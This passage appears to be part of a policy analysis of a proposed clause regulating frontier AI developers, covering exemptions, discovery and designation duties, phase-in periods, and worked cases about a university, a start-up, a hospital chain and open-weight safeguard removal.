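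5. **Core duties.** Exempt developers that file a notice must still protect the model from theft, report critical incidents and make no knowingly false statements. Fines rise with spending.
6. **End of exemption.** An exemption ends before the developer releases the weights. A university's also ends before it sells access. Anyone else who takes control of the model must qualify for an exemption themselves.
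7. **Discovery.** Anyone who learns that their model, whatever its size, could materially help to cause a catastrophe must secure and report it within three days. Within 30 days, they must delete it, transfer it to a developer with full duties or accept those duties.
8. **Designation.** The regulator can impose the full duties on the developer of a single model of any size. It must publish its reasons, and the developer can appeal.
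9. **Phasing in.** Each group of affiliates has one 90-day period to prepare for the full duties, which ends early if it releases weights.

Suppose a university in New York trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to publish its weights. Under current state law, it may have no duties. Under the clause, it would have to file a notice, guard the model during the research and take on the full duties before publication.

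But the full duties don't prohibit publication. If the assessment shows that the model could help someone build a weapon, the university can document the danger, pass its audit and still release the weights. New York's original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed that prohibition. The clause would need a similar one to stop the release.

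It is even weaker for a biological model such as Evo 2, which is far below the compute limit. The developers would have duties only if they discovered a danger or the regulator designated the model, and designation after publication would be too late.

Suppose a start-up with no revenue has raised $5 billion, spends $100 million a month and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Because it has no revenue, it would have only basic duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Under the clause, it reaches the spending limit after three months and has the full duties three months later.

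If the start-up finds a way to train an equally capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations for $100 million, the clause no longer covers it automatically. The discovery rule then gives the start-up a reason not to test the model, since it can't report what it doesn't know. Lawmakers could require a capability test for any model trained with at least 10^25 operations. At the $100,000 per test assumed earlier, this would add 0.1 percent to the start-up's costs.

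The hospital chain from the earlier example fine-tunes a frontier model on its patient records. The fine-tuning takes far less than 2 percent of the limit, so the chain isn't the model's developer and doesn't have to file anything. That is the right result for catastrophic risk, but the clause doesn't protect a patient whose sepsis the tool misses. The chain should therefore still have duties under medical device law or a use-based AI law.

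Someone else could use the same amount of compute to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The clause would make that person a developer with full duties, but a regulator can't enforce those duties against an anonymous user with a rented server. The only dependable time to check how easily users can remove a model's safeguards is before its weights are published.
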